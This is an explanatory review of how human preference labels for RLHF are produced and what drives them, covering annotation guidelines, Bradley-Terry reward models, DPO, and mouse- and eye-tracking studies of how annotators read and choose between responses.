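# Which Parts of a Response Drive Human Preference Labels

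## How a preference label is made and what it is taken to mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. A model that has only learned to continue text makes an unreliable assistant, so its developers have it write more than one response to the same prompt, ask people called annotators which response is better, and train the model towards the kind of response they picked. Each comparison produces a preference label, which records which of two responses an annotator judged better. That response is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

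An annotator may spend minutes reading several hundred words, but the label records only "A" or "B", not what in the text led to that choice. It could be the whole answer, a few passages that stood out, or general qualities such as length and tone. Training will make the model produce more of whatever led to the choice, whether or not it is wanted.

### The comparison task

Annotators' instructions are usually private, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the full guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. This dataset from the chip company NVIDIA contains about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators.

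The annotator sees a prompt, often the latest turn of a longer conversation, and responses from two different models. A response averages about 1,700 characters, or a little under 300 words of English prose. The annotator first rates each response separately on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then compares the two on a six-point scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". The scale has no option for a tie, but the annotator can declare neither response valid. The annotator also writes a sentence or two to justify the choice, and may check facts with a search engine but not with a language model.

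The guidelines rank overall helpfulness as the most important reason to prefer a response, followed by correctness and then clarity, which includes good formatting. Length should normally have no direct effect, but when two responses seem tied, the annotator should lean slightly towards the shorter one. Annotators should judge errors by their seriousness, not their number. In the guidelines' example, which asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, a response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right.

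Between three and five annotators judge each pair independently. Wang and colleagues drop any pair that an annotator declared invalid. For each remaining pair, they average the three verdicts closest to one another, or discard the pair if even those three are too far apart. They also exclude pairs that average zero from reward-model training. Agreement between annotators looks very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa corrects agreement for chance, and 1 is perfect), which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the removal of outliers.

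A simpler version of the task produced a lower agreement score. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare long answers about source documents. Choosing between A and B took about seven minutes per pair, and agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.47. The two kappas are different statistics on different scales, so the gap between them is only a rough indication of the difference in agreement. Still, 0.47 is probably closer to the agreement annotators reach before anyone filters the results.

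Some comparisons are made with much less care than either of these. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes chat products that occasionally show an ordinary user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternative on the screen, so one response is labeled "chosen" even when both are wrong.

### From labels to scores

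Developers cannot ask an annotator about every answer a model might write, so they train a reward model to predict which answer people would choose. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design as a language model with a small extra layer on top. That layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single score for the whole response, however long it is.

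The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and d for the gap r(A) − r(B). Then:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that A is chosen, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities. A score on its own therefore does not measure how good a response is, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, warns against reading it that way.

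In training, A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, and the reward model adjusts its parameters to make the average of this loss small:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−d))

If the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training on that pair pushes the scores nearly three times as strongly. The standard loss uses only which response was chosen, so "much better" and "slightly better" count the same. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write responses that score well.

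Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the language model without a separate reward model. The training aims to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. This relative change replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula.

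### Human labels beside AI judges

Human annotators now supply only part of the preference data. A language model can compare responses instead, and for some prompts a program can check which answer is right. In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert puts the price of one human label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a label from an AI judge at less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model. Some developers send the hard cases to people and the rest to AI judges. Developers have not published the exact mix used for the latest models.

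Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. They trained three small open models on one or the other, at an estimated $1.30 per human example and one to two cents per synthetic example. For general helpfulness, synthetic data did as well or better at every budget where they tried both, but two of the three models beat the best synthetic result when trained on $13,000 of human data. For summarisation, human data never caught up. Another language model judged the results, which might favour synthetic data, although in a small check it agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other.

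The AI judge in such a pipeline replaces a human annotator, and assessing how well it does so requires some idea of what the annotator was responding to. Understanding human labels therefore still matters, even though the case for using them looks weak on price alone.

### What the label leaves out

Suppose response A has five paragraphs, beats response B, and scores one point higher. The one-point difference might come entirely from a correct final paragraph, or each paragraph might have contributed a fifth of it. Or a warm opening might have added three points and a factual error subtracted two. All three explanations give the same 73% probability that A is preferred and the same loss, so we can't use the label to determine which is right.

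If responses with warm openings keep winning across a large collection of labels while everything else varies, a reward model can learn that raters prefer warm openings. But if those responses are also the careful and detailed ones, more labels of the same kind will not show whether raters prefer the warmth or the care and detail.

CH-Wang and colleagues also describe the ordinary label as one bit of information, and say that comparing whole responses makes it hard to isolate what should be improved. When they asked annotators to mark spans (continuous stretches of text, from a word to a paragraph), the annotators marked an average of 4.7 they disliked in each response. An A/B label reduces these objections, more than nine per pair, to one choice.

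Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) starts with response-level scores, which come from judgements of complete responses, and looks for a way to distribute the learning within the response. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the score first among sentences and then among tokens, the words and word pieces a model works with. They caution that a reward model's attention weights may not reflect what each token causally contributed.

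Methods like these can help training, but they divide up the reward model's score, which is different from explaining the annotator's reasons. Chen and colleagues prefer sentences partly because they think people typically judge a response through sentences or other units of meaning. This premise about annotators is plausible, but dividing up a reward model's score cannot test it.

### What developers assume about the annotator

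The Bradley-Terry formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong. The best demonstration comes from outside language. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied people who compared two short clips of behaviour in a simulated task. The usual approach scores a clip by adding up the rewards along it. By that measure, a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall scores higher than a clip of a car escaping the wall with a scrape, if the first clip ends before the crash. Yet most people would prefer the escape. The paper proposed scoring a clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, and this predicted real people's choices better.

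Both versions use the same S-shaped curve to turn a score gap into a probability, and they differ only in what goes into the score. So even a good fit between the Bradley-Terry formula and a set of labels does not show what the annotators weighed.

Treating a label as a preference also assumes that the annotator had one to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that RLHF normally relies on three assumptions, which are that people hold preferences about responses, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining several annotators recovers the true signal. They think this works reasonably well when one response is clearly better, but less well for vague or value-laden questions, where people may form a preference only when asked. Even "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another.

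What a label means also depends on whose judgement it is supposed to express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, providing independent evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. For example, under HelpSteer3's tie-break rule, annotators pick the shorter of two equal responses. The resulting label is sound as an extension of the designers' judgement, but it is very weak evidence that readers like short answers.

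### Three senses of "drive"

Saying that part of a response "drives" the label can mean three things. It can mean that the annotator looked at that part, which eye or mouse tracking can show. It can mean that the part predicts the label, so that responses with more of it win more often across many pairs. Or it can mean that editing the part would change the label.

It is easy to confuse how well an attribute predicts a response's score with how much editing that attribute would change the score. *RATE* (2024), a method for explaining reward models, addresses this confusion. If the helpful responses in a dataset also tend to be long, comparing the average scores of helpful and unhelpful responses mixes the effect of helpfulness with the effect of length. A cleaner comparison is between two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute. Such pairs rarely exist in the data, so someone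 has to write them, and the rewrites are seldom perfect.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses separate tests for the same two things. The first checks whether a proposed explanation points to the response that the reward model scored higher. The second adds the behaviour named in the explanation to the lower-scoring response, or removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores the edited response. This second test is very easy to run on a reward model but awkward with people, because whoever judges the edited pair either remembers the original pair or is not the person who judged it.

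An invented example shows how much the three senses can differ. A user asks what 350 °F is in Celsius for an oven. Response A gives the right figure, 177 °C, followed by a long conversion table. Response B is a single line that incorrectly gives 220 °C. The annotator spends most of the time looking at the table, checks the two figures in a couple of seconds, and picks A. Suppose also that longer responses usually win in this dataset.

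A single wrong number in B, the rejected response, decided the label. The table in A got the attention, and length correctly predicts the label, but neither decided it. Without the table, A would still win because B would still be wrong. If the number in B were corrected, the label might well flip, since both answers would be right and B is quicker to read. Someone who studied only what chosen responses have in common would never find that number.

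### Three hypotheses

The possible answers to what drives labels come down to three hypotheses, and each predicts something different.

- Annotators weigh the whole text. They read most of both responses and choose on the balance of good and bad. A factual error should then cost a response about as much in the last paragraph as in the first.
- A few salient spans decide, where salience is the degree to which something draws attention by standing out from what surrounds it. Editing those spans should flip many labels, while edits elsewhere, even to serious errors, should mostly make no difference.
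- General qualities such as length and tone decide. A program that counts words and bullet points, with no grasp of the content, should then predict labels well. Padding a response or warming up its tone should also change labels while the content stays the same. The oven example shows why the prediction alone would not be enough.

These hypotheses can all hold at once, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines are compatible with all three. Annotators are asked for an overall judgement, but they can treat one wrong answer as worse than two smaller mistakes and use length to break a tie. The mix probably varies by pair. A single span can decide the label when one response is plainly wrong, while length and tone can matter more when the two are close in quality. The whole-text hypothesis is the most demanding because it requires annotators to read both responses in full, and an A/B label doesn't show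 whether they did.

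## What annotators read and what they skip

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what annotators looked at while they chose between two responses. They used a web page that blurs all the text except a small patch around the mouse cursor. Their dataset, PreferRead, contains reading records for about 3,000 judgements. Annotators usually looked at a good part of both responses, but they skipped more words towards the end, and somewhat more in the response they rejected.

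### The PreferRead experiment

The pairs come from the helpfulness part of a preference dataset Anthropic released in 2022. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs at random, leaving out the longest tenth and any pair where both responses had fewer than three words. The responses they kept average about 136 words, and the longest has 338. The prompts average 84 words, and some include earlier turns of the conversation.

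The researchers hired 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Each person completed a tutorial and compared ten pairs of responses for $3, and every pair had three annotators. The page showed the prompt and then the two responses, placed left and right at random. The researchers told annotators to read as normally as possible, read both responses carefully, and decide which was more helpful. After choosing, annotators picked a reason from a short list that included "more accurate" and "more concise".

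The page logs when the cursor enters and leaves each character. Turning that log into reading times takes a few steps:

1. Add up the times for characters in the same word, which gives the length of each visit to that word.
2. Discard visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor probably just passed over the word, and visits longer than four seconds, when the reader was probably distracted.
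3. Add up the remaining visits to get the word's dwell time.
4. Convert the dwell times to z-scores, which measure how far each one lies above or below the average, and sort them into levels from "no duration" to "very long".

Coverage is the share of words with a visit of at least 160 milliseconds. The researchers threw out the 1.9% of trials (one annotator judging one pair) with coverage below 10%.

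The method assumes that the cursor roughly tracks where the annotator is looking. In support of this, earlier psychology experiments found that people reading with a mouse skip words and jump back much as they do in eye-tracking studies, and that the mouse data show similar language effects. But those experiments used only a sentence or two at a time, and PreferRead applies the method to much longer texts.

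### How far annotators read

Annotators' average coverage was 0.55 for responses and 0.59 for prompts, a small but statistically significant difference. Even a careful reader would score well below 1, because readers spend almost no time on words like "a" and "the". The prompt figure is only a rough comparison, since annotators may have skimmed prompts too. In one published example, the annotator spent time on the user's questions but hurried through the assistant's long-winded earlier reply.

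Annotators rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, and skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones, or about 16% and 11% of a response of average length. The difference of about six words is small, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the coverage figure. If annotators covered 55% of a 136-word response, they left about 60 words uncovered, around three times the number counted as skipped. The paper doesn't define a skipped word. Perhaps skipped words are those the cursor never touched, while coverage also excludes words it touched too briefly. Whatever the explanation, the comparison between chosen and rejected responses is more useful than either total.

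de Langis and colleagues suggest that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. That is plausible, but it could also work the other way round. An annotator who gives up on a response because it is dull or hard to follow might never reach the part that would have won them over. Skipping also rises towards the end of chosen responses, so some of it must have a cause other than rejection.

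This result is mixed evidence for the whole-text hypothesis. Annotators generally don't vote after reading only one paragraph. But even without primacy (the extra weight that early items can receive in an overall judgement), they are less likely to see a mistake in the last sentence than the same mistake in the first.

### Going back for a second look

The researchers split each trial into three sections: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. They counted a section as re-read when the annotator left it and later came back, ignoring visits of less than a second. By this measure, annotators re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. They returned to the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, to the prompt in 26.1%, and to the rejected response in 25.4%.

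Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. The researchers interpret this as a final check before submitting, but the second look could equally have helped annotators decide. Annotators may also have just been moving the mouse towards the place where they had to click, though the one-second minimum should remove most visits of that kind.

Annotators did not re-read more often when the two responses were similar in meaning, which is a bit surprising, since similar responses are probably harder to tell apart. How often they re-read varied from person to person, but few did so in all ten trials or in none.

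The paper also reports an average of 2.47 moves between sections. Someone who visits the prompt and both responses once makes two moves, and any return adds at least one more. Since 54% of trials included a return, the average should have been at least 2.54 if every annotator had visited all three sections. Either some annotators never spent a full second in one of the sections, or the two measures count visits differently. The first possibility would matter because it could include people who chose a response after reading only one.

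### Did annotators who agreed read the same things?

Annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.25, which means two annotators picked the same response roughly 62% of the time if the two possible answers are about equally common. Annotators matched the label in Anthropic's original dataset 59% of the time, while the dataset's creators reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. Annotators showed no significant bias towards the left or right response, so position on the screen doesn't explain the disagreement.

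The many disagreements let the researchers compare how people read when they agreed and when they did not. Two of the results fit poorly with the hypothesis that a few salient spans decide the label.

Coverage, the share of the text an annotator read, was nearly the same for annotators who agreed (0.58) and those who disagreed (0.57). If the label depended on a few decisive spans, annotators who read more should find those spans more often and so agree more often, but there was no sign of this.

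The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. But agreement between annotators is a weak test of quality, because two annotators who both skip the last paragraph can agree even though both missed an error in it.

The researchers also compared the words that each pair of annotators focused on, dividing the number both had focused on by the number at least one had focused on. This ratio, the Jaccard index, was 0.16 for annotators who agreed and 0.13 for those who disagreed. If each annotator focused on 50 words, a pair would share about 14 words in the first group and 12 in the second. The difference was not significant at the paper's threshold after correction for multiple tests.

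If the same few striking passages had drawn everyone's attention and determined the verdict, the overlap should have been much higher, at least among annotators who agreed. But 0.16 is difficult to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much overlap chance would produce. Two people who each focused on a random 28% of the words would overlap by 0.16. The measure of focus is probably stricter than the paper's description of it, words with "at least a short duration", suggests. That description seems to include most of the words annotators covered, but two people who covered a random 55% of the words would overlap by about 0.38.

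The results count against the simpler idea that annotators converge on the same passages, and that you can find what decided the label by looking at where they spent the most time. Neither result rules out decisive spans, though. The wrong temperature in the oven example would hardly affect dwell times, and two annotators can look at the same sentence and draw opposite conclusions.

One record from the dataset shows the same pattern. A user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other included an off-topic claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The annotator lingered on the mayonnaise claim and then chose the response that contained it.

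Other reading habits differed with agreement. Annotators who agreed re-read more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The researchers interpret re-reading as a sign of care and going back and forth as a sign of indecision. These are hard to separate, since going back and forth is itself a kind of re-reading. Hard pairs probably explain part of these differences, because they make people slower and less likely to agree.

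### What the blurred screen changes

Reading through a small moving window differs from normal reading. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 participants mentioned the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because it helped them concentrate, and seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down. PreferRead may overstate how carefully annotators read if the window makes them concentrate, or how much they skip if it makes reading tedious.

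The blur also makes striking passages harder to notice. On an ordinary screen, a reader can spot a bold phrase, a list or a number in peripheral vision and jump straight to it. Blurred text hides most of these cues, so annotators have to find such passages by moving through the words. PreferRead is therefore a rather unfair test of the few-spans hypothesis, and it provides very little evidence about how layout affects which response annotators choose.

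The other big limitation is that PreferRead's responses are short. They are on average about half as long as those in HelpSteer3, and the researchers deliberately left out the longest texts. The last fifth of a 136-word answer is a sentence or two, but in a 1,000-word answer it could contain the whole conclusion. Annotators might skip much more of the ending in longer answers, but PreferRead can't show whether they do.

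The webcam study IFLLM and the laboratory study OASST-ETC avoided the blur by using eye trackers while people judged model responses. Both focused on whether people look longer at the response they prefer. Older research on people who judge other kinds of text offers evidence on when evaluators stop reading.

### When other evaluators stop reading

Search companies and researchers pay people to judge whether a document answers a query. *Understanding Reading Attention Distribution during Relevance Judgement* (2018) describes a laboratory study that tracked people's eyes as they did this. The paper proposes that readers first form a preliminary judgement of relevance, then read with that judgement in mind. Features unrelated to the query predicted their attention better than features related to it.

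If preference annotators work in a similar way, they start to favour one response partway through and use the rest of their reading to check that judgement. This would fit the return visits to chosen responses in PreferRead. Later passages would also be less likely to change the reader's mind, because the reader would already have started to make a judgement.

Some evidence suggests that people read less of what they judge unfavourably. *Towards Inferring Web Page Relevance*, an eye-tracking study, found that the probability that someone would continue reading a web page was a good predictor of whether they considered it relevant. This resembles the extra skipping in rejected responses, but neither finding shows whether reading less is a cause or a result of the unfavourable judgement.

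But annotators don't always stop reading early. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues, 2020) starts from a pattern in MS MARCO, an older collection of questions and answers, where the answers drew mostly on words from the beginning of each passage. The researchers suspected that annotators had dismissed passages whose answer did not appear early enough.

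To test this, they cut documents into snippets of about 120 to 130 words, close to the length of a PreferRead response. They asked 87 computer science students to judge the snippets and select the relevant words. For half of the presentations, they swapped the first and second halves of the snippet. If the students stopped reading early, they would miss answers in whichever half came second, and the words they selected would cluster near the top of the screen.

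The students showed no bias towards the beginning of the text. They were slightly less likely to select words from the first and last sentences on the screen, possibly because the cut had removed some of the context. Hofstätter and colleagues note that MS MARCO had shown annotators a ranked list of results, while their own tool showed one snippet at a time. Their students also had to select text to support a favourable judgement, which gave them a reason to look for it. The study recorded selected words and did not track eyes, so it can't show exactly how much anyone read. The selections are still decent evidence that people will get to the end of a text this short if the task requires it.

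The students also agreed fairly well on which words were relevant. On ten snippets that they all judged, individual students' selections had a kappa of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 against the majority's. That is a different statistic from PreferRead's 0.16, and finding the answer to a specific question is easier than choosing the more helpful reply. But the result suggests that people can agree on which words matter even if their dwell times differ a lot.

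Research on essay marking suggests that training also matters. In *Assessment of L2 student writing*, Eckstein, Casper and colleagues (2018) tracked the eyes of ten university writing teachers as they graded one essay by a student whose first language was not English. The five who taught English as a second language tended to skim and scan for information to base a grade on. The five composition teachers read more deliberately and did not decide on a grade until they had reviewed the whole text. Ten teachers and one essay are only limited evidence, but the result suggests that annotators with the same instructions may still read differently because of habits from their other work.

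Other essay studies examine the order of categories in the rubric, the list of criteria that raters score. According to a grant report by Ballard (2017), Winke and Lim suggested in 2015 that primacy might help explain why raters are inconsistent. For a dissertation from the same project, *The Effects of Primacy on Rater Cognition* (2017), Ballard had 31 novice raters score the same 20 essays twice, five weeks apart, with the rubric's categories in opposite orders. A category's position affected how important raters thought it was, how much attention they paid to it, and how severely they scored it. The effects were strongest for the first and last categories.

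This doesn't show whether raters finished the essays. But the order in which HelpSteer3's annotators rate the separate qualities might affect their final choice even if they read every word of both responses.

### Looking at a text without using it

Studies of machine translation give the best reasons to be careful about dwell time. In *How do Humans Evaluate Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Abdelali and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they scored English translations of Spanish sentences from 0 to 100. Depending on the set-up, the screen also showed the Spanish original, a human translation for reference, or both, along with the surrounding sentences.

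The evaluators spent only 7% to 26% of their time on the translation they were scoring. When the screen showed both the original and the reference, they took longer over the task but spent less time on the translation, averaging under three seconds compared with more than four when it showed only one of the two.

Half of the evaluators did not know Spanish. When the screen showed only the translation and the Spanish text, this group spent 82% of its time on the Spanish. Guzmán and colleagues think these evaluators may have developed rules of thumb, such as matching names, numbers and dates. That could be right, but they still spent most of their time looking at text they mostly could not understand. A dwell-time map would make the Spanish look like the main influence on their scores.

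People may look at text without registering it. *From Skimming to Reading* (2014) recorded users' eye movements and their own reports of which search results they had read. Users did not report reading 45.8% of the results they had looked at. The figure for annotators is probably lower, because search results are much easier to glance past than a response someone has been paid to evaluate. PreferRead's minimum of 160 milliseconds per word excludes the briefest glances, but meeting it doesn't show that the reader took anything in.

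Reading patterns still carry some information about the verdict. Sajjad, Guzmán and colleagues (2016), in *Eyes Don't Lie*, had six evaluators score two translations each of 60 sentences, then tried to predict from eye movements which translation an evaluator had scored higher. Backward jumps within the translation predicted this correctly about 61% of the time, and the best combination of jump measures did so about 63% of the time. Evaluators' scores agreed with each other on which translation was better about 66% of the time, so the eye movements did fairly well for a method that ignored the words.

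This prediction assumed that bad translations are hard to read and make readers look back. In PreferRead, annotators mostly went back to the response they preferred. The first kind of re-reading is a jump of a few words within a difficult sentence, while the second is a return to a whole response after reading something else. A simple count of second looks would combine the two, so researchers could mistake confusion for approval. Sajjad and colleagues also planned to study evaluators who score a translation before they finish reading it, but did not measure this in the experiment.

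## Whether people look longer at the response they choose

People usually look slightly longer at the response they choose, though much of the extra looking may happen after they have decided. Psychologists have debated for more than twenty years whether looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it or only follows the choice, mostly by studying choices between snacks or faces. The answer affects how we should interpret records of people judging AI output, including the return visits to chosen responses in PreferRead.

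### A model in which looking changes the choice

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) asked 39 Caltech students to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10. The students then made 100 choices between two snacks while an eye tracker recorded which one they were looking at. To give them a reason to choose honestly, they had to eat the snack they had picked in one randomly selected trial. They still picked the snack they had rated higher just 78% of the time.

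The researchers explain these choices with the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person builds up evidence until there is enough to decide. A running total starts at 0, and the person picks the left option if it reaches +1 or the right option if it reaches −1. The new idea is that people discount the option they are not looking at. Write L and R for the values of the left and right options, and θ for the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The total then drifts at a rate proportional to:

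- L − θR while the person looks at the left option
- θL − R while the person looks at the right option

If θ is 1, looking makes no difference, and if it is 0, the person ignores whatever they are not looking at. A θ of 0.3 best fitted the students' choices, so a snack lost 70% of its value while a student was looking away from it. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, θ averaged 0.52 and was below 1 for 35 of the 39.

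Suppose the left option is worth 5, the right option is worth 6, and θ is 0.3. Looking left gives a drift of 5 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.2, and looking right gives 0.3 × 5 − 6 = −4.5. Someone who looks at both equally has an average drift of −0.65, which favours the right option. But someone who looks left 70% of the time has an average drift of 0.7 × 3.2 + 0.3 × (−4.5) = 0.89, which favours the left option even though it is worth less. The average drift favours the left option when the person looks at it more than about 58% of the time.

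The drift only changes the odds, because the model also adds random noise every millisecond. With the speed and noise that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, and assuming the person's gaze switches back and forth quickly, the odds are roughly these:

| Time on the left option | Discount factor | Average drift | Chance of choosing left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.3 | −0.65 | 34% |
| 70% | 0.3 | +0.89 | 71% |
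| Any | 1 (no discount) | −1.00 | 27% |

The last column comes from a standard formula for a noisy total that drifts between two barriers. With these estimates, the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−drift)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the average drift in place of the score gap. Without a discount, the drift is L − R, so choices depend only on the two values, whereas a discount makes them also depend on where people looked. If annotators applied this discount and always spent 70% of their time on the left response, a reward model would learn to score it about 0.9 points above the right one, even though it is actually one point worse.

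The effect reverses when both options are bad. If the left option is worth −5 and the right one −6, looking left gives a drift of −3.2, which pushes the person towards the right option. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (2021) cites some evidence for this reversal. Earlier experiments found that people are more likely to choose items they look at longer, but less likely if the items are unpleasant. So an annotator who looks longer at a bad response isn't necessarily more likely to choose it.

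### Does looking cause liking?

Krajbich and colleagues found that students tended to choose the snack they had looked at last, and the one they had looked at longer overall. Their model predicts both, but they caution that these data alone can't establish that looking influenced the choice. People might simply look longer at what they already like.

An earlier experiment tried to show that looking and liking influence each other. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003), in *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, asked people to decide which of two faces was more attractive. People looked at both faces equally at first, then more and more at the one they were about to choose. When the faces were closely matched, people were looking at that face about 83% of the time just before they decided. The researchers call this the gaze cascade. They think liking a face makes people look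 at it, and looking at it makes them like it more, until they decide.

To test the second half of that loop, they controlled how long people looked. Two faces alternated on opposite sides of the screen, one for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. People chose the face they had seen for longer about 59% of the time after six or twelve rounds, but 51% of the time after two, which is no better than chance. The effect also disappeared when people kept their eyes still, so it seems to depend on moving the eyes towards a face and not just on seeing it for longer.

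This is better evidence of causation than any record of people looking freely, but tripling the viewing time moved choices by only nine percentage points. Later experiments have not settled the question. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) pooled experiments that manipulated attention and describes the evidence as "mixed and highly contended". Changing how long people looked had the largest effect, followed by changing where they looked last and then where they looked first.

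It is also unclear how much the effect depends on liking. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing people's attention also biased their perceptual judgements, which don't involve liking. *Attention biases preferential choice by enhancing an option's value* compares perceptual and preference judgements and reports a larger effect on preferences. Choosing the more helpful response involves both kinds of judgement, since part of the task is working out which response is correct.

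The strongest challenge to the original model comes from a paper that Krajbich co-wrote. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) reanalyzes the 2010 snack data and several similar datasets to test two predictions.

The first prediction is that the last look matters more when both snacks are appealing. With θ at 0.3, looking away from a snack worth 8 removes 5.6 points, while looking away from one worth 2 removes 1.4. In the data, the last look did not matter more for appealing pairs, and in some datasets it mattered less.

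The results did not support the second prediction. People's bias towards looking at the snack they chose was about the same whether or not the choice matched their own ratings. If extra looking leads people to choose a worse snack over a better one, the bias should have been especially large when the choice contradicted the ratings.

Zylberberg and colleagues then built a model in which looking has no effect on the choice. In the model, people decide first, then move their eyes to the option they have picked and press the key. The eyes usually move before the finger does, so the last look is usually at the chosen option. Averaged over many trials, these sudden eye movements look like a gradual shift, so the model reproduces the gaze cascade without a feedback loop. It also predicts that people will keep moving their gaze to the chosen option just after they press the key, and most participants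 did.

But this model doesn't explain everything either. In trials with only two or three looks, people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it, and such an early look is hard to explain as coming after the decision. The overall link between looking time and choice was also stronger in the data than in the model. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* used brain imaging and found that looking at an option strengthened the signals that track the accumulated evidence. This gives some further support for looking having an influence during the decision.

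Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a choice probably reflects both the decision and its aftermath. I think that is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, and that gaze in the last second or so before the click mostly reflects the aftermath.

### Choosing between AI images

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar experiment on a task close to preference annotation. Thirty people each saw 60 prompts with two AI-generated images side by side, picked the better one, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They took 11 seconds per pair on average.

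The gaze cascade appeared again. People divided their gaze about evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, then shifted toward the image they chose, which received about 80% of their gaze by the end. Over the whole trial, they spent 2.30 seconds on the chosen image and 2.13 seconds on the other, a very consistent difference of only 0.17 seconds.

The last second could account for most or all of that gap. If the viewer looks only at the two images during that second, and the share of gaze on the chosen one rises steadily from 50% to 80%, the chosen image gets about 0.65 seconds and the other 0.35, a gap of 0.3 seconds. The gap would still be 0.17 seconds if the viewer looked elsewhere for over 40% of that second.

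The researchers also tried to predict the choice from gaze. The location of the last look alone predicted the choice correctly 76% of the time, while the location of the first look did no better than chance. When they left out the last look's location and used total looking time, number of looks and similar measures, accuracy was 68%. They take this as a sign that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial. That may be true, but the totals still appear to include the time spent on the last look, so it would still influence the prediction.

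Their result on confidence is more useful for judging label quality. People switched between the images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. In PreferRead, annotators who disagreed with each other also went back and forth more, so frequent switching might be a decent warning sign that a label is close to random.

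### Webcam and mouse records from real conversations

Responses take longer to read than images take to view. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) recorded workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, as they read text from language models. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each, spending at least 90 seconds. In one version of the task, two models answered side by side and the worker marked the better response. In the other, the worker saw one response at a time and compared it with the previous one.

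The website recorded mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second. It estimated gaze with an ordinary webcam, which each annotator had to calibrate to at least 70% accuracy. The researchers removed 24 of the 83 annotators for poor summaries of their conversations or too little evidence of reading, which left 59. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 records, including 695 from side-by-side comparisons.

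On average, annotators paid more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. This was clearest in long responses, where they spent longer near the top and moved down slowly. In short responses, they soon reached the end and reread the text. But individuals varied a lot. Some read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and returned to earlier text, and some barely read the response.

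Attention centred on the opening words in the right box, but on the end of the first line and the start of the lines below in the left box. Annotators also read the left response faster. Chang and colleagues think the layout of the page changes where people look. That is plausible, but a webcam that placed everyone's gaze slightly too far to one side could produce part of this pattern. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat a few words in a webcam heatmap as the words that mattered.

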